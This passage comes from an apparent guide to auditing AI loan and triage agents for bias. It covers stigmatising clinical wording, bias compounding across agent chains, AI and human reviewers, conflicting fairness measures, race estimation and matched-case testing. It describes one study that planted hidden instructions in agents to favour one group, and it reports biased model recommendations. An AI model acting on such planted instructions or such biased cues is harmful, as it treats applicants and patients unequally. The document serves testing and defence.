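The emergency agent depends on staff notes, some of which describe patients in ways that suggest doubt or blame. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested how such wording affects nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote neutral notes about invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then made versions with up to 21 stigmatising phrases. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

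The models chose among four treatment options for each patient. For a sickle cell pain crisis, these ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a large dose of a strong opioid. The researchers scored the least intensive option 0, the two in between 50 and the most intensive 100. They ran each version of a note with 128 combinations of name, age, gender and other personal details.

All nine models recommended less intensive care after reading stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence shifted decisions significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Phrases that expressed doubt had the largest effect on treatment. The effect was strongest for fibromyalgia, which has no objective marker to confirm the patient's account.

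The wording mattered much more than the demographic details, so a tester who only swaps the name on a note could miss racial bias that reaches the model through the wording. Huang and colleagues cite research on racial bias in how clinicians record patients' credibility. If clinicians express doubt about Black patients more often, a model that treats every name alike will still recommend less care for Black patients. To test the emergency agent for this, a tester needs to vary the wording of notes as well as the names, and check how often doubtful wording appears in each group's real notes. Loan files have the same problem when they include free text, such as a branch officer's comment that an applicant "claims" to have a second job.

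The experiment probably overstates the effect of tone alone, because some of the rewritten phrases also change the facts. In one neutral note the patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed, while in the stigmatising version he "frequently" overuses it. A careful doctor might take that difference into account. The scoring also counts more intensive treatment as better, which isn't always true of opioids.

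The researchers tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Giving the model more room to reason reduced the effect without removing it. Having the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well.

### Whether extra steps amplify bias

A simple calculation suggests that small biases should compound over an agent's steps. Suppose an application has to pass four checks, each of which passes 95% of group A but only 90% of equally qualified applicants from group B. About 81.5% of group A (0.95⁴) and 65.6% of group B (0.90⁴) pass all four, so the gap grows from 5 points to almost 16. This assumes that every step favors the same group and that no later step corrects an earlier one.

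*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that in chains of agents with roles such as judge, doctor and lawyer, the final agent was significantly more biased than the first with every model tested.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted bias in some agents so that they could compare the bias of individual agents with that of the whole system. The agents predicted which students would pass a course, and some had a hidden instruction to favour women in borderline cases. The researchers calculated a bias score by adding the fall in women's predicted failure rate to the rise in men's, both relative to a run without the instruction. If women's rate fell from 30% to 25% and men's rose from 30% to 32%, the score would be 0.07.

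In the largest system, one agent explained patterns in the data and another made predictions. A third settled the cases where those predictions disagreed with a conventional machine-learning model. These are the scores for mathematics students:

| Language model | Three agents biased one at a time, effects added up | All three biased at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
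| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

In Wu and colleagues' figures, the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects in only two of the five models. They emphasise Gemini, where it is nearly twice the sum, and describe similar patterns in other models, which the figures don't support.

When only the predicting agent was biased, the system with the conventional model had 74% less bias on average than one without it. The reduction was smaller when all the agents were biased, because more cases then went to the third agent, which also favoured women. A lender's scoring model might similarly reduce the bias from a language model, provided the scoring model isn't biased itself.

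Nobody planted any bias in the study closest to lending. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, put language models into groups of three. The groups discussed whether a bank customer was a high credit risk, or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, usually until all three agreed. In one format, each model read what the others had said so far. In the other, each wrote a draft alone and revised it after reading the other drafts. The researchers measured bias mainly as the gap between men and women in the accuracy of the predictions. Three of the groups that predicted income had very different results:

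| Models in the group | Gap for each model alone | Gap after open discussion | Gap after separate drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The group with Mistral Nemo was more biased than any of its members, so testing the members individually would have missed the extra bias. But the test covered only 488 people, and fewer than ten changed predictions could account for the rise from 0.115 to 0.133.

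Across all 20 groups, discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly. The median change was a fall of about 3% in the income task and 8% in credit scoring. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% in the income task and 45% in credit scoring.

Madigan and colleagues also report that some gaps grew by up to a factor of ten, which can sound worse than it is when a group is compared with a less biased member. Grok 4 alone had a gap of 0.023 in precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct. The group it joined had a gap of 0.256 after open discussion, about eleven times as large. But Claude Sonnet 4, in the same group, had a gap of 0.277 by itself, so the group's gap had moved towards that of its most biased member without exceeding it.

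Morla and colleagues simulated extra steps by adding instructions, and found that disparity didn't rise steadily as they added more. Extra steps can make bias worse but often don't, and tests of the separate parts can't yet predict which will happen. So a lender has to test the assembled agent, and test it again after replacing one of its models.

### Adding a second agent as reviewer

Developers sometimes add a step so that one agent can check another. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) simulated a disaster in which patients arrive over time and need one of a few hospital beds. Each patient had a twin with the same medical details and one different characteristic, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. If the twins got different outcomes, Arslan counted the pair as a case of bias.

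In one set-up, a single model assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. The other used a pipeline of nine agents, of which four assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the decisions. Both set-ups ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Arslan also varied how quickly patients arrived, whether there were five beds or eight, and whether the auditors could review one decision per time step or as many as they needed. Twelve runs of each combination gave 192 simulated episodes and 2,304 pairs.

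The pipeline was not measurably fairer than the single model. Twins got different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs with the single model (79 of 1,152) and 6.1% with the pipeline (70 of 1,152), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The pipeline's advantage was that it caught some of the bias. The single model almost never objected to its own decisions, while agents in the pipeline flagged 70% of the biased outcomes. The other 30% went through without any flag. Most of those came from the runs with overloaded auditors:

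| Auditors' capacity and queue | Cases reviewed | Bias caught in reviewed cases | Biased outcomes never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited reviews | 100% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| One review per step, in order of arrival | 65.6% | 85.7% | 43.8% |
| One review per step, riskiest first | 91.7% | about 86% | 20.8% |

The overloaded auditors judged cases about as well as before but reviewed fewer of them. The overall catch rate is the share reviewed multiplied by the share caught on review, so with the ordinary queue it was 0.656 × 0.857, or 56%. Arslan then reran those episodes with a queue that prioritized refusals and decisions whose explanation named a protected attribute. The auditors reviewed 91.7% of cases with no extra capacity. Unflagged bias fell from 43.8% to 20.8%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.092).

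These percentages rest on few cases. They are consistent with 38 biased pairs with unlimited reviews, 32 with the ordinary queue and 24 with the reordered one. The experiment also had no control pairs of identical cases, so some twins may have got different outcomes by chance or because a bed ran out after the first twin's case. Arslan doesn't report how often the auditors raised false alarms. Other models may also behave differently.

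Reviewing risky cases first is sensible, but risk needs to be defined carefully. If a loan agent approved someone at an unfairly high interest rate without mentioning nationality, that decision would go to the back of Arslan's queue.

### What a human reviewer adds

A human underwriter can phone the taxi firm, or learn that a gap in someone's earnings was parental leave. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a case study of credit lending that human judgment is essential in ambiguous cases. But an underwriter has no otherwise identical applicant from another group to compare with, and may have read the agent's recommendation before looking at the evidence.

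In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues measured how such recommendations affect people's choices. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had done a set of sums or played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that used both and strongly favoured men.

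The researchers warned the people with the biased AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it as readily as the others followed the fair one. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no preference, and those with the biased AI favoured men.

This happened even though the professionals didn't follow the AI closely. When it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms rather than blind trust, but even this weak influence reversed the direction of discrimination.

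People can also rely on AI recommendations much more heavily. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. With results this far apart, a bank can't assume that its own underwriters will catch the loan agent's mistakes. To find out, it could have some underwriters decide before they see the recommendation and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who see it first.

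In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals asked Gaudeul and colleagues for better guidance on when to override an AI. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and continuously monitoring the decisions people make with AI. That monitoring should include cases where people reject the AI's advice, because the professionals also overrode the fair AI to choose the kinds of applicants they preferred.

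## Choosing which kind of unfairness to measure

A bank has to decide which differences between groups would count as unfair before it tests the loan agent or the underwriters who use it. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), who work for the French banking and insurance supervisor ACPR, sort the many published measures of group fairness into three families: equal approval rates, equal error rates and equal reliability. A tester can also compare matched cases, which are copies of one case that differ only in the signal of group membership.

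In these formulas, P(x given y) means the share of people with y who also have x.

| Measure | Formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | P(approved given A) = P(approved given B) | Both groups get loans equally often. |
| Equal error rates | P(refused given A and would repay) = P(refused given B and would repay), and P(approved given A and would default) = P(approved given B and would default) | The agent makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. |
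| Equal reliability (calibration) | P(default given A and score s) = P(default given B and score s) = s, for every score s | A score of 10% means a 10% risk in both groups. |
| Same decision for matched cases | decision(x, A) = decision(x, B), for every case x | Changing only the group leaves the decision unchanged. |

Testers often compare approval rates using an impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the most favoured group's rate. If a lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, the ratio is 50/70, or 0.71. For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent of calibration is that the same share of refused applicants would have defaulted in each group.

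An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. The debt rule described earlier would pass every matched comparison, despite its 20-point gap in approvals. An agent that penalises older members of group B and favours younger ones can approve both groups at the same rate overall while failing many matched comparisons.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 10% of group A and 20% of group B would default. A model flags applicants as likely defaulters, and the lender refuses everyone it flags. In both groups the model catches 60% of the defaulters, and half of its flags are correct. For 1,000 applicants from each group, the numbers have to be these:

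| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged (60%) | 60 | 120 |
| Good payers flagged (as many again) | 60 | 120 |
| All good payers | 900 | 800 |
| Share of good payers wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 15% |

A good payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused a loan, although the model's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it catches the same share of defaulters. The lender could require that only 6.7% of good payers be flagged in group B too, which would be 53 people. If the model still caught 120 defaulters, 69% of its flags in group B would be correct, compared with 50% in group A. If instead half of its group B flags were still correct, the model would catch only 53 of the group's 200 defaulters.

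Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If p is the default rate, v is the share of flags that are correct and d is the share of defaulters caught, then the share of good payers wrongly flagged is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d.

In the example, the result is 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.067 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15 for group B. If both groups have the same v and d but different p, the results must differ.

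Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated, defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and so do good payers. All three can hold only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of good payers, y the average score of defaulters, and p the group's default rate. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its default rate, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too. The exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1, so the right-hand side is 0/0 and p can take any value. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three conditions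 requires nearly equal default rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result applies to human judges and loan officers as well as to software.

Both papers respond to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants shows that both claims were correct. In these data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so if the tool's high-risk ratings were equally reliable, its error rates had to differ in some way between the groups. The calculation uses recorded reoffending rates, though, and these may differ partly because the police watch one group more closely.

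### Who bears the mistakes

Chhun and colleagues apply each family of measures to an example with 100 loan applicants in each group, where 80 applicants in group A and 50 in group B would repay.

| The bank equalises | Approved, A and B | Good payers refused, A and B | Approved applicants who default, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 60 and 60 | 25% and 0% | 0% and 17% |
| Error rates | 74 and 50 | 10% and 10% | 3% and 10% |
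| Reliability | 80 and 40 | 5% and 24% | 5% and 5% |

Requiring equal approval rates makes the bank reject good payers in group A, and requiring equal reliability makes it reject good payers in group B. The table can't show which rule costs the bank most, because the example assumes the bank can identify good payers perfectly in the first row but not in the others.

The impact ratio is 0.68 in the second row (50/74) and 0.50 in the third. So a bank that refuses 10% of good payers in each group would fail the four-fifths screen, which treats any ratio below 0.80 as a warning.

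### Weaknesses of the four-fifths screen

Lenders borrowed the screen from US federal hiring guidelines. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The commission had said that rescinding them wouldn't affect how other agencies interpret and apply them, as the National Law Review reported in July.

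Chhun and colleagues find no scientific basis for the 80% line, which began as a simple warning sign. It works poorly when approval rates are very high or very low. If a lender approves 98% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio of approval rates is 0.82 and the lender passes, although it refuses group B ten times as often. If it offers a special rate to 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other, the ratio is 0.75 and the lender fails, although the difference is only half a percentage point.

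The screen also doesn't account for sample size. With ten applicants in each group, approving five from the first and three from the second gives a ratio of 0.60, and approving one more from the second raises it to 0.80. Each group should be compared with whichever group has the highest approval rate, as in the benchmark by Morla and colleagues. A tester who assumes that this group is White men will miss a gap between two other groups.

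### Choosing for the loan agent

Chhun and colleagues suggest asking whether the law requires equal approval rates, whether the groups differ in risk, and which kind of mistake matters more. They find no legal requirement for equal approval rates in French or EU finance. Where default rates differ a lot between groups, they prefer equal error rates or equal reliability. Equal reliability protects against lending to people who can't repay, and equal error rates protect good payers from refusal.

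For the loan agent, the first priority should be testing matched cases, meaning applications that are identical except for the applicant's group. A difference in default rates between groups is a poor reason to give those applications different answers.

The lender should then check the scoring model's calibration, because the agent also proposes interest rates. If members of group B who are scored at a 10% risk of default actually default only 6% of the time, they are being charged interest for a higher risk than they pose.

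Next, it should compare the shares of good payers refused in each group. This is the most direct measure of wrongful refusal, but it requires outcomes for refused applicants, and Chhun and colleagues report that methods for estimating these have had mixed success. The impact ratio requires only approval rates, so it can serve as an early warning from the first day. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but a ratio above 0.80 doesn't show that the agent is fair. In the first example here, good payers in group B faced more than twice the risk of wrongful refusal, yet approval rates were 88% and 76%, a ratio of 0.86.

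Equalising error rates usually means using a different cut-off for each group, so two people with the same risk can get different answers. The lender can measure a gap without having to close it that way. It could look for better information about group B instead.

### Choosing for the emergency agent

In triage, making a seriously ill patient wait usually does more harm than rushing a healthier one through. The main comparison should therefore be missed emergencies, meaning the share of patients who turned out to need critical care but whom the agent placed at level 3, 4 or 5. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need critical care:

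| | Missed emergencies | False alarms | All errors | Harm, if one miss counts as ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | 90 | 95 | 140 |
| Group B | 15 | 80 | 95 | 230 |

The agent has the same overall error rate in both groups, but it misses three times as many emergencies in group B. The weight of ten is only an illustration. Clinicians should choose the weight and write it down before anyone sees the results. The hospital should report both miss rates as well as the gap, since an agent that missed ten more patients in group A would close the gap without helping anyone.

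Because the agent advises a nurse, calibration matters too. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration doesn't depend on any later decision, which suits scores that inform a person's judgment. About the same share of level 3 patients in every group should later need intensive care, so that the nurse can read level 3 as the same risk whichever group a patient belongs to.

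Calibration isn't enough. If 10% of group B needs critical care and the agent gives every member of the group a 10% risk, its scores are perfectly calibrated for that group but don't help identify which patients need the care. A tester should also check how often, within each group, a patient who needed critical care got a higher score than one who didn't.

All of these measures depend on the outcome the tester chooses. A calibration check against cost instead of illness would have revealed little bias in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

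### Crossing the groups

A tester who compares men with women, and then Black with White applicants, can find nothing and still miss a large gap. These approval rates assume equal numbers of applicants in all four cells:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| White | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The impact ratio is 1.00 by race and 1.00 by sex, but 0.71 for Black men and for White women. To catch gaps that separate checks by race and sex can miss, Morla and colleagues compare all six combinations of three racial groups and two sexes. Financial firms rarely do this. In workshops the ACPR held in 2025, participating banks and insurers looked almost only at one characteristic at a time.

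Cells shrink quickly when testers combine characteristics. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 cells, so 1,000 applicants leave an average of 25 in each. Some testers require at least 30 people per cell, but with 30 people and an approval rate of 60%, the margin of error is still about 18 percentage points either way. Chhun and colleagues recommend setting the minimum case by case, and merging cells or widening age bands where necessary. They think most financial firms could manage two or three characteristics at once. Matched cases avoid this problem because testers can create as many as they need for each cell.

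### When nobody recorded race

To compare groups, testers need to know who belongs to which one. The best source is usually what people say about themselves. US mortgage lenders can use this, but US law restricts most other lenders from asking about race, as Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) explain in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. Self-reports have gaps because some people decline to answer, and the categories can be too broad. For example, the US census puts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino origin in one "Asian" group.

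When people haven't reported their race, US analysts usually estimate it from surname and address. This method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, is still standard and has a role in fair-lending enforcement, according to *ℓBISG* (2026). For each group, it multiplies together the group's share of the population, the share of the group with that surname, and the share of the group living in that neighbourhood. It then divides each product by the sum of the products for all groups.

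Suppose group A is 80% of the population and group B is 20%. A certain surname is four times as common in B as in A, and members of B are three times as likely as members of A to live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying each group's population share by these relative frequencies gives 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 4 × 3 = 2.4 for B. Someone with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood therefore has a 2.4 / (0.8 + 2.4) = 75% chance of belonging to B.

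These probabilities can be accurate and still give the wrong gap in approvals. Imagine a lender with two kinds of applicant:

| Name and address | Applicants | Chance of belonging to group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1,000 | 75% | 650 |
| Type 2 | 1,000 | 25% | 750 |

Suppose the lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, regardless of name and address. That would produce exactly these totals, and the true impact ratio would be 0.75, which fails the four-fifths screen. One common method assigns each applicant to their likelier group, which gives approval rates of 75% and 65% and halves the gap. Another counts each type 1 applicant as three-quarters of a member of B and a quarter of a member of A, which gives 72.5% and 67.5%, a gap of 5 points. The lender would pass the screen under either method.

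McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that the fractional method often understates gaps, while assigning each person to one group can overstate or understate them. They tested estimates on North Carolina voters, whose race is on file. The share registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between Black and White voters, but the most popular method estimated a gap of only 24.1 points. Their own correction, which uses surnames differently, estimated 48.5 points.

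Fisher and colleagues, who work for the vendor Stratyfy, propose a simpler correction, fitting a line through the approval rates. In the example, approvals fall by 10 points as the chance of belonging to group B rises by 50 points, so the line predicts a 20-point fall from 0% to 100%, which matches the true gap. On partly simulated Los Angeles mortgage data, the typical error in the Black–White impact ratio fell from 10.6 points to 2.2, though some of that improvement came from matching the race estimates to applicants' incomes.

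The line is correct only if name and address have no effect of their own on approval. If the lender also penalises poor neighbourhoods, for instance, the estimate is biased. In that case, Fisher and colleagues suggest using surnames alone, though this is less precise.

Even this assumption is doubtful for an AI agent that reads names. Suppose the loan agent reacts to the name itself and approves 65% of type 1 and 75% of type 2 applicants, regardless of their actual group. The table would look the same, but the true gap would be 5 points and the line would overstate it fourfold. The lender can't tell from the table which explanation is right, but testing matched cases that differ only in the name can help.

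The probabilities also contain errors. *STRATA* (2025) cites research showing that the method often misclassifies minority residents of affluent areas as White. If those applicants are also more likely to get loans, the mistake distorts the measured gap. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds that the census often undercounts minorities and that its surname files omit many of their less common surnames. The method also needs tables of surnames by race, which few places outside the United States are likely to have.

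### The price in accuracy

Critics often object that correcting any of these gaps must greatly reduce accuracy. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested this on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The lender hadn't recorded ethnicity, so Alcarva used postcode and surname to identify a disadvantaged group, about 23% of applicants.

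The study compared three types of model, each with and without a correction. Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good payer, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Correction | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Gap in approving good payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a simple statistical model) | None | 0.734 | 0.67 | 16.5 points |
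| Logistic regression | Reweighting | 0.723 | 0.85 | 8.6 points |
| Boosted decision trees | None | 0.783 | 0.61 | 19.3 points |
| Boosted decision trees | Training against a second model that tries to guess the group | 0.765 | 0.84 | 10.4 points |
| Neural network | None | 0.792 | 0.58 | 20.5 points |
| Neural network | Changing some borderline decisions | 0.774 | 0.81 | 11.2 points |

Reweighting makes some past loans count more in training and others less, so that group and default are no longer linked. Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers belong to the disadvantaged group and 150 of the 1,000 default. Without a link, 30 of the defaulters would come from that group. If 50 do, each of their loans counts as 30/50, or 0.6, of a loan.

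By these figures, reweighting raised the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The corrected decision trees were more accurate and fairer than the uncorrected simple model. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is weaker than people assume.

However, some of the study's figures contradict each other. For the uncorrected simple model, the study reports approval rates of 11.4% for the disadvantaged group and 17.1% for everyone else, but it also reports that the model approved 52.8% and 69.3% of the good payers in those groups. About 85% of borrowers repay, so approving 52.8% of the good payers would mean approving at least 45% of applicants. The reported approval rates are close to the default rate and may actually be the shares flagged as likely defaulters, which would reverse the meaning of the gap. The impact ratio of 0.67 is calculated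 from these rates, so it is unreliable too.

The simple model's predicted probabilities also look poor. Their average squared error is 0.162, while giving every applicant the same 15.2% risk would give an error of 0.129. The model's listed predictors also include membership in the disadvantaged group, although the text says the model didn't use it. The study is therefore weak evidence for a correction with little downside, even though a peer-reviewed version has since appeared.

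There are better reasons to doubt that making a model fairer always makes it much less accurate. Sometimes the unfairness is itself an error, as in the earlier example of borrowers with short credit histories. Adding their records from abroad should make the model both fairer and more accurate. But if two groups default at different rates and the lender insists on equal approval rates, it will usually have to refuse some safer applicants and accept some riskier ones. Chhun and colleagues describe a similar split in the research, between studies that find the trade-off inherent and studies that attribute it to poor data and design. A lender can measure the trade-off for itself by running each version of the model at the cut-off it will use, then counting the extra defaults and the extra loans to borrowers who repay.

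## Building matched test cases

Matched cases differ only in the signal of group membership. Testing with them doesn't require repayment records or estimates of anyone's race, so a lender can do it before releasing the agent.

The method comes from experiments on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively Black names, such as Jamal Jones. Résumés with White names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with Black names. Having a White name increased callbacks by as much as eight more years of experience did.

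Each employer typically got four different résumés, and the random assignment evened out differences in their quality over the whole experiment. Someone testing software can remove those differences by submitting the identical file under every name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models with 24,024 pairs of résumés each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed across model generations. This is another reason to repeat a test after changing the agent's model.

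### One application, step by step

The hospital worker who drives a taxi at weekends makes a good test case because the applicant meets the lender's limit only if the agent counts at least $4,444 of the $5,000 monthly income.

1. Pick the decisions to test. Here they are the agent's recommendation, the income it credits, the interest rate it proposes and its requests for more evidence.
2. Write or sample the cases. The taxi driver's file is one, and a useful test needs dozens, with different jobs, debts and credit histories.
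3. Hold the merits fixed. Every copy has the same earnings, debts and dates.
4. Vary one signal, in this case the name. The tester has to change it on every pay slip, bank statement and credit record. Otherwise an agent that looks for discrepancies may find two names in one file and suspect fraud.
5. Run every copy separately, as a new request with the agent's memory cleared, so that the agent can't compare the copies.
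6. Record the decision, any scores and any requests for information, even when the final decision is the same.

These invented results use names from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues:

| Name on the file | Income credited | Recommendation | Proposed rate | Asked for a letter from the taxi firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Walsh | $5,000 | Approve | 6.4% | No |
| Emily Walsh | $5,000 | Approve | 6.4% | No |
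| Jamal Washington | $4,400 | Refer to senior underwriter | None | Yes |
| Lakisha Washington | $4,500 | Approve | 6.6% | Yes |

The agent approved Lakisha Washington, but it credited less of her income, proposed a higher rate and asked for an extra document. A tester who recorded only the recommendations would miss these differences.

The flip rate is the share of matched cases in which changing only the group signal changes the decision. For n applications and groups A and B, it is

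flip rate = (number of applications x where decision(x, A) ≠ decision(x, B)) / n.

Suppose the tester runs each of 50 applications twice, once with a White man's name and once with a Black man's name. In five, the agent approves only the copy with the White name, and in one, only the copy with the Black name. The decision flips in 6 of the 50 pairs, so the flip rate is 12%. The gap in approval rates is (5 − 1)/50, or 8 percentage points. If three flips had gone each way, the flip rate would still be 12% but the gap would be zero, so a tester should report the number of flips in each direction. Some flips will also be random, because an agent may give different answers to the same file.

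Some benchmarks instead measure the share of cases in which the copies don't all get the same decision. That share tends to rise as the tester adds groups, so it isn't comparable with a flip rate for two groups.

Mistakes in matching can look like bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on hiring, lending and triage. In a side experiment on hiring, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the researchers had tested the original and reworded instructions on different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 when they compared scores on the same ones.

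### What a name conveys

Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to choose names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped the few that people didn't associate with the expected race.

Even a well-chosen name conveys more than race. Morla and colleagues showed their 30 names to ten volunteers, who identified the intended race every time. The volunteers associated Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, but never White names. In 95% of ratings, they assumed that a person with a Hispanic name was foreign-born. If an agent treats Jamal Washington worse than Greg Walsh, it may be reacting to race, apparent class or both.

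Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether social class explained their result by looking up the education of mothers who gave their children each name. The mothers' education had little relationship with callbacks, which suggests that class wasn't the explanation. That check covers employers in two cities, and a language model could respond differently. For the lender, separating race from class mainly helps explain why the agent treats names differently. The difference is a problem in either case, since neither race nor the social class a name suggests is a reason to refuse a loan.

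Using several names per group keeps the effect of one unusual name from looking like a group effect. Morla and colleagues used five names for each combination of race and sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used two, and also ran their medical cases with race and sex stated outright. They tested both names and explicit labels because a model trained to be careful about protected attributes might respond more cautiously to a label.

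The way a test signals a user's race can change its conclusion. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race by first name, by an explicit label, by earlier conversations with the user, or by rewriting the question in African American English. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some of these signals and to disfavour them with others.

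For each question, the researchers also measured how far a signal of the user's race moved the model's answer from the one it gave without the signal. These shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of signal was the same, but at only about 0.66 between different kinds of signal for users of the same race. So the kind of signal affected the pattern of answers more than the race it indicated.

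A high correlation doesn't rule out bias, because a model could lower every salary it suggests to Black users by $1,000 and still produce a correlation of 1. The signals can also affect answers for reasons unrelated to race, as the earlier conversation about converting a Cadillac to electric power might. For the loan agent, a tester should use signals that appear in real files, such as names, addresses and the wording of letters, and report the results for each separately.

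### Finding decisions nobody thought to test

Agents make many small choices besides the more obvious ones to test, such as approvals, interest rates and urgency levels. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for bias in everyday choices. They started from a survey that sorts Americans' activities into 17 domains, including childcare, shopping and government services. GPT-5.4 turned these activities into scenarios, each with two reasonable options. It then played 20 invented people from each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and made a choice for each person.

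The researchers found 506 scenarios, across all 17 domains, in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. The total doesn't measure how common such bias is, because the researchers discarded scenarios without a clear difference and let the model try again up to three times. The model was also imitating members of each group, which is a different task from judging their loan applications.

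The researchers showed 500 US adults pairs drawn from 306 of the scenarios and asked which case in each pair more deserved a bias review. Across 8,010 choices, a scenario about socialising before a job interview ranked highest and one about extending a child's bedtime reading ranked lowest. Participants prioritised high-stakes decisions and cases in which every character in a group made the same choice. The size of the gap between groups affected priority only for political ideology, and the domain explained just 6.4% of the variation in priority.

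Such rankings are useful for suggesting tests but are a poor reason to rule tests out. On pairs that the researchers used repeatedly, participants chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance, although the combined ranking still separated some cases clearly. Some participants also dismissed a difference because it matched their own stereotypes. One defended a gap in childcare decisions by saying that men are normally more hands-off with children.

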